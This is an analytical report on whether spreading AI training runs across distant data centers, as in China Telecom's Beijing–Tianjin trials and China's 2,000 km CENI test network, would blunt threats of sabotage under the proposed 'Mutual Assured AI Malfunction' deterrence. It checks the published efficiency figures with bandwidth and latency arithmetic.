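# Training AI across many sites as protection against attack on a few large clusters: the Chinese trials and the evidence

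## The threat to a few large clusters, and how a training run can be split

Multi-site training means training one AI model at several distant data centers under a single operator. Developers have turned to it mainly because they struggle to find enough electricity in one place for the largest models. A training run for one of the most capable models lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which developers prefer to keep together in a few very large data centers. A state that feared a rival's progress could threaten to disable those data centers, but the threat might not work if the rival could spread the run over many sites. China is the main example because Chinese telecom companies have tried multi-site training in the field.

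A "site" here means one data center location that an attacker would have to disable separately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, similarly counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not they share a network. A "cluster" is a group of AI chips connected by a fast network so they can all work on one job.

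The largest AI data center in operation in November 2026, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a common yardstick) to about 760,000 in late May 2026. Chinese sites are smaller. Alibaba's Zhangbei site reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

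Epoch AI makes these estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A private institute's ability to make such estimates is some evidence that the largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI also warns that it has more trouble finding data centers below about 100 megawatts, and that a data center may not be used entirely for one training run.

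### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) The paper argues that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would sabotage the other's project first, and because each knows this, both may be deterred from trying. Sabotage could escalate from espionage to covert interference and cyberattacks, and finally to physical strikes on data centers, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. This depends largely on AI computing power being concentrated in large data centers that satellites can see, although the paper allows that AI may later need less centralization. *AI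 Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) likewise argues that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it is describing a dynamic that may soon exist between major powers, much as Cold War analysts described nuclear deterrence, and is not advocating attacks on anyone's facilities. Critics doubt, among other things, that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough to act in time, or that losing a project would deter a determined rival.

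*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says such a standoff can remain stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's work and enough capability to sabotage it. Spreading a run over many sites could weaken both conditions, since smaller sites are harder to find and an attacker has to disable more of them.

Much of the threat does not depend on the number of sites, though. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most AI laboratories, and to supply chains for advanced chips that powerful states could block for months or years. A country that moves its chips from one site to ten does little to fix either weakness. Multi-site training could therefore work completely and still leave much of MAIM in place. It could defeat the part of the threat that depends on a few large and visible targets, but whether it does so depends on how the run works.

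### What happens in a training step

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the words that came next. They then calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would improve the predictions. This list of corrections, called the gradient, has one entry per parameter. The chips apply the corrections, and the next step starts from the updated model. A large run can repeat this more than a million times.

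No single chip could finish such a run, so developers divide the work. The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. Suppose two equal sites share a batch of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each site computes a gradient from its half of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients, and both apply the average. The two copies started out identical and made the same correction, so they are still identical. Up to rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed all million tokens. If one site has more chips, it takes a larger share of the batch.

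The exchange in the middle is called synchronization. Without it, each copy of the model would be updated on different text and the copies would drift apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what such methods mean for AI governance, reports that simply synchronizing less often severely degrades training for this reason. Low-communication training methods let the copies train alone for many steps while avoiding most of that damage. The best-known family of these methods is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

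Developers can also split the model itself, either by placing different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or by dividing the arithmetic inside a layer among chips (tensor parallelism). These chips have to exchange data many times within one training step, so the usual plan is to keep them inside one data center and use data parallelism between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* follows that plan and gives two precedents. Google used data parallelism to train its Gemini 2.5 model across several buildings, apparently close together, and the chipmaker Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

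### What distance costs

The price of splitting a run is the time that synchronization takes. To a good approximation:

synchronization time = signal delay over the distance + data sent ÷ link bandwidth

Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the delay is about 5 microseconds per kilometer. Each switch along the way adds about 28 microseconds, by Epoch AI's figures, which is small enough to ignore for a few dozen sites. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link can carry each second.

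If a model has 10 billion parameters and each entry of its gradient is stored in 16 bits, the gradient is 160 billion bits. Sending it over a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) takes 1.6 seconds. If the two sites are 1,000 km apart, the signal delay adds 0.005 seconds, for a total of 1.605 seconds. If the computing part of each step takes 4 seconds and the chips sit idle while they synchronize, they train for 4 seconds out of every 5.6, or 71% of the time. The same arithmetic for other models and links, also at 1,000 km, gives the following:

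| Model size | Link | Synchronization time | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 100 Gbps | 1.6 s | 71% |
| 10 billion parameters | 1,000 Gbps | 0.17 s | 96% |
| 10 billion parameters | 0.06 Gbps (a typical internet upload speed) | 44 minutes | under 1% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 100 Gbps | 160 s | 2% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 10,000 Gbps | 1.6 s | 71% |

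The last column gives the run's relative efficiency (its speed as a percentage of the same run in one data center), assuming that synchronization inside a single data center takes no time. The real loss is often smaller than the table implies, because operators can do part of the exchange while computing continues.

Distance hardly matters in these examples. The fiber would have to be 320,000 km long, eight times the circumference of the Earth, for the signal delay to equal the 1.6 seconds of sending time in the first row. An operator who can afford the bandwidth can therefore put the sites at opposite ends of a large country, which helps make an attack harder.

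This seems to conflict with a more pessimistic account in Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In it, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, says that the chips in a run update each other several times a second, that every connection along the route adds delay, and that over long distances even the speed of light becomes a limit. The disagreement is mostly about how often the sites have to exchange data. If they do so once per step, a delay of 5 milliseconds is negligible in a step of several seconds. If a step needed two hundred sequential exchanges between sites, the delays alone would total one second. Delay is therefore a good reason to keep tensor parallelism within one site, but a much weaker objection to data parallelism. Erdil's other point, that the problem gets harder as models grow, does apply to data parallelism. The two rows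 for a trillion-parameter model show that a hundred times more parameters need a hundred times more bandwidth for the same result.

When bandwidth is scarce, the remaining option is to send less data. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which computing a step takes 4 seconds and synchronizing over the public internet takes 60. If the copies of the model synchronize after every step, the chips do useful work 6.25% of the time. If they synchronize once every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, the figure rises above 97%. Other low-communication methods still synchronize at every step but send less data each time. Kryś and colleagues cite early studies in which the resulting models were comparable to or better than those from ordinary training, but they leave open whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

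### One operator or many contributors

Writers on AI policy often treat two arrangements as one, and Kryś and colleagues proposed separate terms for them. In distributed training, also called multi-site training, one organization coordinates chips in distant places. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between its data centers. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips over the internet and no single owner controls the run. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on chips on different continents, synchronizing them every 38 minutes. The terms are still used inconsistently. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" for a run that a single company would control from end to end.

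A fully decentralized run would have no headquarters or off-switch for someone who wanted to stop it. In a peer-to-peer design, machines coordinate directly with each other, so if one fails, the others reorganize and continue training. No project has yet reached full decentralization, as Kryś and colleagues note, but it is a stated aim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the spread of these methods as a serious problem for governments that hope to regulate AI through its hardware, because frontier runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

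Training the largest models over the internet is still a distant prospect because ordinary connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the largest model that could synchronize in under ten minutes at 600 million parameters, assuming upload speeds of about 60 megabits per second and no low-communication methods. Low-communication methods have raised the limit to around 10 billion parameters, but when Kryś and colleagues wrote, those models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is unlikely to produce frontier models. A government that wanted the most capable model and also feared a strike would more plausibly train across several of its own sites, connected by dedicated fiber. This would keep most of the speed, but the single operator would still be exposed to espionage and cyberattacks.

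### Many sites, one run, and the loss of a site

Dispersal means spreading a country's AI chips, or a single training run, over many places. Arguments about it tend to mix claims that need separate evidence.

Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia in August 2026. The number of sites in a country matters to an attacker who wants to destroy all its computing power, and to anyone estimating how much would survive, but it does not show whether any two sites can work on the same model. If a country has thirty sites but trains its most advanced model at one of them, the other twenty-nine do not make that run any less exposed until the operator can move it.

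The formula applies when one run uses many sites, and most of the engineering effort has gone into this case. But a run split over ten sites can't necessarily continue on nine. In ordinary data parallelism, every copy waits at the end of each step for the gradients of all the others, so if one site fails, the rest stand idle. Kryś and colleagues call ordinary data parallelism fragile for this reason, and Epoch AI lists the extra points of failure among the drawbacks of a split run. If each of ten sites works 99 days out of 100 and failures are independent, all ten are up together on only about 90 days out of 100 (0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904), and a run that needs all of them loses the other ten. Without some tolerance for failure, spreading a run over ten sites also gives an attacker ten places where a single success would interrupt it, which may make the run easier to stop than before.

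A run may also survive the loss of a site, and this ability would defeat a threat of strikes. It requires an up-to-date copy of the model somewhere else. Operators routinely save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model from which a run can resume, and they can store them far away. The model in the 10-billion-parameter example has 20 gigabytes of parameters, which the 100 Gbps link carries in 1.6 seconds. A real checkpoint is a few times larger because it includes the training algorithm's running records. Data parallelism makes recovery even easier because every site already holds the whole model after each synchronization. If a site is destroyed, the run loses that site's work since the last exchange, which is one step in ordinary training or about half an hour in the low-communication case above.

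The software must also notice the loss and carry on with fewer copies, which ordinary data parallelism does not do by itself, and enough chips must survive. A checkpoint is of little use to an operator with nowhere to load it, which is the main weakness of a single giant cluster. If ten equal sites share a 100-day run, one is lost on day 50 and the software resumes at once, the other nine finish the second half in about 56 days, so the model arrives about six days late. If five sites are lost, the second half takes 100 days and the delay is 50. These figures ignore the time needed to rebuild links and rebalance the work. The delay depends on how much computing capacity survives, so the size of the surviving sites matters as much as their number.

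China Telecom's trials between data centers tested whether one training run can use several sites, and how much speed it loses by doing so. Google DeepMind's work on a failure-tolerant version of DiLoCo tested whether training continues when part of the system drops out. No training experiment can measure how long strikes would set a whole country back, because that depends on its total stock of chips and how widely it has spread them.

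## China Telecom's trials between data centers in Beijing and Tianjin

The best-documented Chinese attempts at multi-site training come from China Telecom, one of the country's three large state-owned telecom operators. Its engineers and colleagues at Huawei, which makes network equipment and AI chips, wrote a journal paper about one run. China Telecom also announced two trials on fiber already in the ground. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* covers one over 120 km, and Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* covers one over 500 km. Both are the company's own account, with no outside measurements. In all three cases, 1,024 chips trained a single model and lost less than 5% of the speed they would have had in one data center.

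China Telecom named physical space, energy costs and geography as the limits on a single data center, and did not give protection from attack as a reason for the trials. It also linked the 500 km trial to "East Data, West Computing", a national program that moves computing work from the crowded east to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. 周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) report a similar view across the industry in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper for the research institute Purple Mountain Laboratories. In that view, models with trillions of parameters will need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, which are hard to power and house in one cluster. China Telecom's engineers therefore measured how much speed a split run loses and whether it continues through ordinary network faults.

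| | 120 km trial | 500 km trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 design, 175 billion parameters | 177 billion parameters |
| Chips | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Ends of the fiber route | two data centers in Tianjin | Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing |
| Bandwidth between the ends | 800 Gbps per wavelength, no total published | 3.2 Tbps |
| Relative efficiency | over 95% | 97% to 99% |

Some reports give the model 175 billion parameters and others 177 billion because there were two trials. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and engineers often use its design as a standard test load. China Telecom did not name the 177-billion-parameter model, and the company's range of 97% to 99% covers more than one model and more than one way of exchanging data.

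Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues published *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* in the journal *Tsinghua Science and Technology* in July 2026. They used 1,024 GPUs (the chips most developers use to train AI) in two data centers 120 km apart and limited the loss of performance to 3%. They submitted the paper in June 2025, so the main experiments are probably at least a year older than the publication date. They call the run the first production deployment of language-model training across data centers. Google had already trained Gemini 1.5 across data centers, so the claim can be true only of some narrower category, such as runs over a published distance this long.

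### Getting a gradient through a narrow link

Chips inside a site can send each other far more data than a long-distance link can carry. In the 500 km trial, China Telecom reported 102.4 terabits per second (Tbps) of bandwidth on the computing side and 3.2 Tbps on the link between the ends, a ratio of 32 to 1. The link figure is consistent with the trial's "800G" transmission. A fiber can carry many wavelengths of light at once, and each wavelength in the trial carried 800 gigabits per second (Gbps), so four carry 3.2 Tbps. The computing-side bandwidth works out to 100 Gbps for each of the 1,024 chips. If every chip sent data across the long link at once, each would get about 3 Gbps.

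Engineers from both companies had been working on this problem for some time. In *Framework of Distributed AIDC Network*, Li, Ji and Zhu (2024) proposed a common framework for "lossless" connections between data centers, which do not drop data when they are busy. The system that Lei and colleagues tested has one part that reduces the data crossing the link, one that controls how fast each server sends, and one that decides which data goes first.

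Every copy of the model needs the sum of all the gradients, from which it can compute the average. Halving and doubling is a standard way to do this by exchanging data in pairs. Suppose there are eight copies of the model, four at each site. In each halving round, every copy swaps part of its gradient with a partner and adds what it receives to the part it kept. The part each copy is responsible for halves every round, so after three rounds each copy holds the finished sum for one-eighth of the gradient. In the doubling rounds, partners swap finished parts until every copy has all of them.

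| Round | Partner | Each copy sends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (halving) | same site | 1/2 of the gradient |
| 2 (halving) | same site | 1/4 |
| 3 (halving) | other site | 1/8 |
| 4 (doubling) | other site | 1/8 |
| 5 (doubling) | same site | 1/4 |
| 6 (doubling) | same site | 1/2 |

With the rounds in this order, only the smallest pieces cross the long link. Each of the four copies at a site sends an eighth of the gradient twice, so one gradient's worth of data leaves each site per step. If the copies had started with partners at the other site, each would have sent half a gradient twice, for a total of four gradients' worth per site. With 16 copies at each site, starting with the other site would send 16 times as much data across the link. This is an illustration, but it matches the purpose Lei and colleagues give for their optimized version, which is to control communication traffic within the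 data center.

**Traffic control for each server.** Sending less data does not prevent congestion if many servers send at once. Switches hold the surplus in a small memory and discard data once that memory is full. The protocols common in AI clusters recover badly from this, because the sender may have to repeat everything that followed the lost packet. Inside one building, an overloaded switch can signal the senders within microseconds. From the far end of a 500 km path, the signal takes 2.5 milliseconds to reach the senders, and the last data they sent before it arrived takes another 2.5 milliseconds to reach the receiving site. At 3.2 Tbps, the receiving site has to absorb 2 gigabytes of data after it signals the senders to stop.

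Lei and colleagues therefore adjust each server's traffic separately throughout the run. With the usual eight chips per server, 1,024 chips fill 128 servers, and an equal share of a 3.2 Tbps link is 25 Gbps per server. If servers stay within their shares, the link stays full without overflowing. Adjusting the shares during the run also lets busy servers use capacity that idle ones would leave unused.

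A training step ends only when the last piece of the exchange arrives, so packets that are holding up the run matter more than packets from a transfer with time to spare. An ordinary switch forwards both in the order they came. Lei and colleagues' Fast Flow Pipeline moves these critical packets ahead in the queue. This does not add bandwidth, but it shortens the wait for the slowest transfer, which sets the pace for all 1,024 chips.

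The complete system did better than baseline methods without these optimizations.

### A 500 km path between neighboring cities

China Telecom used an optical loopback to make a short route behave like a long one, so the chips were not 500 km apart. At the far end of the route, light passes into another fiber that brings it back, without going through a receiver. Engineers can repeat this to reach the length they want. For example, a signal that crosses a 70 km route seven times has traveled 490 km.

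In the 500 km trial, the loopback ran between Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, and Yinghai, a town on the southern edge of Beijing. The two are roughly 40 to 70 km apart on a map, depending on which part of Wuqing one measures from, so the chips were at most about 70 km apart. China Telecom did not publish how it divided the 1,024 chips between the two ends.

The 120 km path also used what the company calls "multiple loopbacks", this time between two data centers in Tianjin. A signal that turns back and still finishes at the far site must cross between the sites at least three times. If it took the same route each time, the two data centers were at most 40 km of fiber apart.

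Lei and colleagues, however, describe two data centers 120 km apart. The number of chips and the distance match the 120 km trial, and a 3% loss fits the announced "over 95%", so the paper and the announcement may describe the same set-up. If so, 120 km is the length of the fiber path, and the buildings were much closer together. If not, the paper describes the widest real separation of the three.

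A loopback is a fair test of the physics. A signal that travels through 500 km of fiber arrives 2.5 milliseconds late wherever the fiber ends, and it weakens and picks up noise much as it would on a straight line. The trials also used fiber in the field rather than spools in a laboratory. A loopback is weaker evidence about operations, since a real 500 km run would involve more local networks and more equipment along the way. It is weaker still as evidence about protection. Data centers in neighboring cities are separate sites, but a country that spread its chips for safety would want them in regions that do not depend on each other.

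### Whether 97% is believable

The formula for synchronization time gives a rough check. The gradient of a 177-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per entry, is 2.8 trillion bits. A 3.2 Tbps link carries it in 0.885 seconds, and 500 km of fiber adds 0.0025 seconds. If the chips stood idle during the exchange, each step would need about 29 seconds of computing to reach a relative efficiency of 97%.

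That is a realistic length for a step on older chips. A training step takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on batches of 3.2 million tokens. At 40% of peak speed, 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020, need about 27 seconds for such a step. The same number of newer H100 chips need about 8 seconds, which lowers the relative efficiency to about 90%. China Telecom did not say which chips it used. It could also have let the chips keep computing during part of the exchange, which would raise all of these percentages. The reported result is therefore plausible, but it would be harder to repeat on faster chips with the same link.

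Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) were much more pessimistic about distance in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*. They work for Corning, which makes optical fiber, and simulated data-parallel training of GPT-3 on up to 8,192 GPUs in two data centers. Training on H100 chips took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km on standard fiber as at 0.3 km, and training on A100 chips took about four times as long. They put the best distance between two clusters at 10 to 100 km.

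As with Erdil's objection, the disagreement is mostly about how many exchanges must happen one after another. The simulated chips synchronize layer by layer, as each part of the gradient becomes ready. GPT-3's gradient is 350 gigabytes, or 3,500 messages of 100 megabytes. If each message had to arrive before the next one left, a 500 km path would add 2.5 milliseconds 3,500 times, or nearly 9 seconds per step. China Telecom's result implies that its chips spent little time waiting like this. In the simulation, delay was the main obstacle, since doubling the bandwidth improved results by no more than 0.66%. In the 500 km trial, by the formula above, bandwidth was the main constraint.

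A measurement on real fiber is better evidence than a simulation of whether a 500 km run can work. But the simulation does show that the result could get worse with faster chips or smaller models, because both leave less computing time during which the sites can exchange data without delaying training. A trial that ZTE (2026), another Chinese equipment maker, reported in March fits this pattern. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs in three data centers, over 600 km and 16 channels of 800 Gbps. The link had four times the bandwidth of China Telecom's 500 km link, and the model was less than half the size, yet ZTE concluded that delay had become a key factor in efficiency. Its press release gives no percentage to compare with China Telecom's.

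### When the link fails

A split run depends on its link as well as its chips, and the 120 km trial included tests of bit errors, failed wavelengths and broken fiber. Losing one 800G wavelength could cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, a drop that lost bandwidth alone does not easily explain. If a link with four wavelengths loses one, the exchange in the example above lengthens from 0.89 to 1.18 seconds, which adds about 1% to a 29-second step. The larger drop suggests that data assigned to the failed wavelength was lost or delayed, and that all the other chips waited for it. Alternatively, the 120 km link may have had very few wavelengths.

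China Telecom also found that a break in the fiber lasting more than 100 milliseconds could significantly slow the training or stop it. The cause is more likely to be connections between chips timing out, which the training software treats as a failure, than the lost time itself, because a tenth of a second is negligible beside a step of many seconds.

Both trials handled faults by moving traffic to another route before the fault affected the software. A wavelength-switched optical network detects the fault and redirects the light. China Telecom reports that it did so within 50 milliseconds, while trouble began at 100 milliseconds. For the 500 km trial, the engineers credited faster optical switches, faster handling of control messages and quicker signal recovery at the receiving end.

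Live networks at the time did not necessarily reroute this fast. ZTE's *Joint Release of World’s First C+L Band Integrated 80×800G WDM Trial Results* (2025) describes a test on China Telecom's live network in which switching wavelengths to a new route took about 30 seconds. That is about 600 times as long as 50 milliseconds, and far longer than the interruption that might halt training. The test was mainly meant to demonstrate capacity, and the engineers may not have tried to make rerouting fast. Even so, a multi-site run cannot count on an ordinary long-distance network to recover fast enough.

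The 500 km trial used China Telecom's Xirang platform, which manages computing work across many data centers, to handle faults that would interrupt training despite rerouting. The company says Xirang saves checkpoints, locates a fault within seconds and resumes training within minutes. Even a few dozen such stops would add little time to a run of several weeks if most of the chips were still working.

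### From a thousand chips to a frontier run

Even if each of the 1,024 chips matched an Nvidia H100, they would amount to less than 1% of the computing power at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. They are also a small part of what China Telecom owns. *解码中国电信AI范式革命* (钱 and 郝, 2026) reports that the company has more than 900 data centers, with nearly 8 gigawatts of power capacity in total. That gives it plenty of places to put chips. Its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, said in December 2026 that it had six clusters in the 10,000-chip class, all with Chinese chips, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). He also said that it would build gigawatt-scale campuses, in addition to the 16 it has in the 100-megawatt class.

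China Telecom carried out the main stage of training for its own leading model, Xing4.1-Preview, on a single cluster of 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*, which relays a report by the South China Morning Post, gives the model's size as 285 billion parameters and describes this setup. A cluster of that size fits in one data center, so the company did not face the power shortage that motivates multi-site training. The decision does not show that splitting the run would have failed, but it does show that a company with working experience of multi-site training still preferred one cluster when it had the choice.

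With more chips, the transfer between sites would also take up a larger share of each step. Suppose ten times as many chips work on the same batch of text, cutting the computing time per step from 29 seconds to 2.9. The gradient is the same size, so it still takes 0.89 seconds to cross a 3.2 Tbps link. If the chips wait for it, relative efficiency drops from 97% to about 76%. An operator could reduce this loss by using larger batches, overlapping more of the exchange with computing, or buying more bandwidth. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a link in the United States that carries 57.6 Tbps between two data centers 300 km apart. That is 18 times the capacity of China Telecom's 500 km link, and in this example it would raise relative efficiency to about 98%.

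Other Chinese researchers trained a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 10,000 chips in up to nine clusters, with 6% overhead compared with a single cluster (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Di-PS*). Clusters can be next to each other, though, so the number of clusters alone does not show that a run used distant sites.

China Telecom's two trials each linked only two sites, so they did not test the extra points of failure that more sites would add. The company reported no test in which a whole site dropped out, and its rerouting requires working chips at both sites.

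China Telecom tried two ways of dividing the training between sites, and they differ in what would remain if one site were lost. With data parallelism, the surviving site would still have the whole model, but with pipeline parallelism across the link it would have only some of the layers. Pipeline parallelism can send much less data, however. GPT-3's layers pass on 12,288 numbers for each token, so a batch of a million tokens requires about 0.2 trillion bits in each direction, compared with 2.8 trillion for the gradient in data parallelism. In the 120 km trial both methods kept more than 95% of single-site speed, and an operator who cared only about bandwidth might well choose the pipeline. The run would then survive the loss of a site only if the operator had stored a recent checkpoint of the whole model somewhere else.

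## China's 2,000 km test network and what other operators have announced

China Telecom tested multi-site training over at most 500 km of fiber. On December 3, 2025, China began operating a research network whose director, Liu Yunjie, claims 98% relative efficiency over 2,000 km. Liu is chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, the Nanjing institute that produced the white paper on why the industry splits training runs. If his figure held for the largest runs, a Chinese operator could train across sites in different regions of the country with almost no loss of speed.

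### One network with two names

English reports use two names for the same network. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) calls it the China Environment for Network Innovation, or CENI, and Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) calls it the Future Network Test Facility. Both describe Liu's project, with 55,000 km of optical links across 40 cities, and a demonstration that moved 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in about 1.6 hours. "Future Network Test Facility" translates the Chinese name, which appears in the original newspaper account, 金凤's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), written for the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

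The State Council put the project on a list of 16 major science facilities in 2013, and full construction began in 2020, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021). It is meant for general network research and can carry 128 different networks and 4,096 experiments at once.

The most important feature for AI training is deterministic networking, in which the operator reserves capacity and schedules data packets to keep delay and losses within promised limits. Delay and losses on the public internet have no guaranteed limits. Liu wrote in October 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of packets halves transmission efficiency and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to zero (translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). According to All About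 Industries' *China tests CENI, its new data highway*, Liu reported that an earlier test over 13,000 km and 13 provinces had no packet loss and variations in delay below 20 microseconds.

Gizmodo's headline overstates the evidence. The 40 cities and 55,000 km refer to the whole network, while the training claim concerns a distance of 2,000 km. None of these accounts describes a run that used all 40 cities.

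### Checking the published numbers

Moving 72 terabytes (576 trillion bits) in 1.6 hours (5,760 seconds) takes a rate of 100 Gbps. Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* gives the same rate. But 金凤's original account describes two test channels of 50 Gbps each, one deterministic and one ordinary, and a single channel would need 3.2 hours. The two together, at the speeds the team measured, would need about 1.7 hours, so the published time may cover both.

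When the team added 50 Gbps of competing traffic, the deterministic channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell from about 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps. This test is a better measure of the network than the comparison with the traditional internet, which supposedly needs 699 days to move the same data. That figure implies a connection of about 9.5 Mbps, which is slow even for a household.

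Liu also said that a model in the 100-billion-parameter class needs more than 500,000 training steps, and that each step takes about 16 seconds on the new network. At 500,000 steps, that is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the engineers switch off the deterministic functions and add competing traffic, he said, each step takes at least 20 seconds longer. This adds about 116 days to the whole run, which agrees with Liu's "several months". These totals are projections from the time of one step, and 金凤 does not report that anyone completed such a run. They also compare a protected link with an unprotected link under heavy load, the comparison that most favors the new network.

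Liu did not say how many chips the team used, which model it trained, or how much bandwidth the sites had between them. The bandwidth matters because the gradient of a 100-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per entry, is 1.6 trillion bits, which a 100 Gbps link needs 16 seconds to carry. In ordinary data parallelism, exchanging the gradient would therefore take up the whole step. Either the sites had a much faster link than the one in the telescope demonstration, or they split the training some other way.

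### A test on 24 chips

The figure probably comes from a test described in the white paper from Liu's laboratory. In August 2025, four months before the network opened, 周 and colleagues reported a relative efficiency of 97.95% over 2,000 km of fiber. The distance, the rounded percentage and the institute all match Liu's claim, although neither Liu nor the white paper links the two. The 16-second step must come from another source, since the fastest step in the white paper's tests took 54.5 seconds.

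The test used 24 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which are weaker chips designed to comply with American export limits. Together they have less raw computing power than four H100s. The team built a model with 101 billion parameters by extending Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, to 70 layers. They divided the layers into six consecutive groups, gave each group four chips, and spread the groups over two data centers. The white paper places these in Qingyang, in the northwest, and Hangzhou, near the east coast, about 1,300 km apart in a straight line. If the machines were in those cities, the sites were much farther apart than in China Telecom's trials.

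周 and colleagues use pipeline parallelism between the sites. They keep data parallelism inside one data center and tensor parallelism inside one server, so only the pipeline's traffic crosses the long link. If the stretched model kept Mixtral's usual 4,096 numbers per token, a step on 30 sequences of text sends about 32 billion bits in each direction. Data parallelism between the sites would have required exchanging the gradient, which would have been 50 times as large. When the team cut the link to 0.4 Gbps, the run continued at about a third of its single-site speed, whereas one gradient exchange would have taken 67 minutes.

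The headline figure is the best of a wide range of results:

| Set-up | Sequences per step | Time per step | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data center | 30 | 60.7 s | 100% |
| Two data centers | 30 | 68.4 s | 89% |
| Two, with competing traffic on an ordinary network | 30 | 171.1 s | 35% |
| Two, with competing traffic on a deterministic network | 30 | 70.2 s | 86% |
| Two, with computing and sending at the same time | 30 | 64.4 s | 94% |
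| One data center | 128 | 210.4 s | 100% |
| Two data centers | 128 | 214.8 s | 98% |

The third and fourth rows are good evidence for the deterministic network. Competing traffic made the run take two and a half times as long without it and barely affected the run with it. The 98% relative efficiency came from processing about four times as much text per step, which made each step so long that the 4.4 seconds lost to distance had little effect. The batch was about 2.1 million tokens, a normal size for a large model, so the comparison is fair. The main limitation is the small number of chips. At 215 seconds a step, the 500,000 steps in Liu's example would take 3.4 years. A developer would use many more chips, and with ten times as many, the same 4.4 seconds would lower relative efficiency to about 83%.

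When a training pipeline is split between sites, recovering from the loss of one site depends on checkpoints. The scheduler built by 周 and colleagues stops every part of a job when one part loses its chips to a more urgent job. It saves a snapshot first so that the job can resume later, and the team wants it to copy checkpoints to several data centers. Restarting the job at a different data center is left to a possible later version. That is reasonable for a system meant to let companies rent a few dozen chips from whichever owner has them free, but an operator preparing for an attack would need this function before anything else.

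### What the other operators have disclosed

At a trade fair in Barcelona in March 2026, China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator, presented GSE-DCI, a system for connecting AI data centers. It claimed 98% relative efficiency in tests on clusters more than 100 km apart, according to MForum.ru's *China Mobile представила на MWC2026 маршрутизатор 115,2 Тбит/с для соединения ИИ-кластеров* (2026). Qiu Baohua, deputy general manager of China Unicom, the third big state operator, said in September that his company had achieved "industry-leading" training across regions on mixed chip types. His speech, reported in China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026), included no distance, model size or efficiency figure. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, worked with China Telecom and China Unicom on a training run over 1,500 km, also with mixed chips.

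| Announcement | Distance | Chips | Model | Relative efficiency | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
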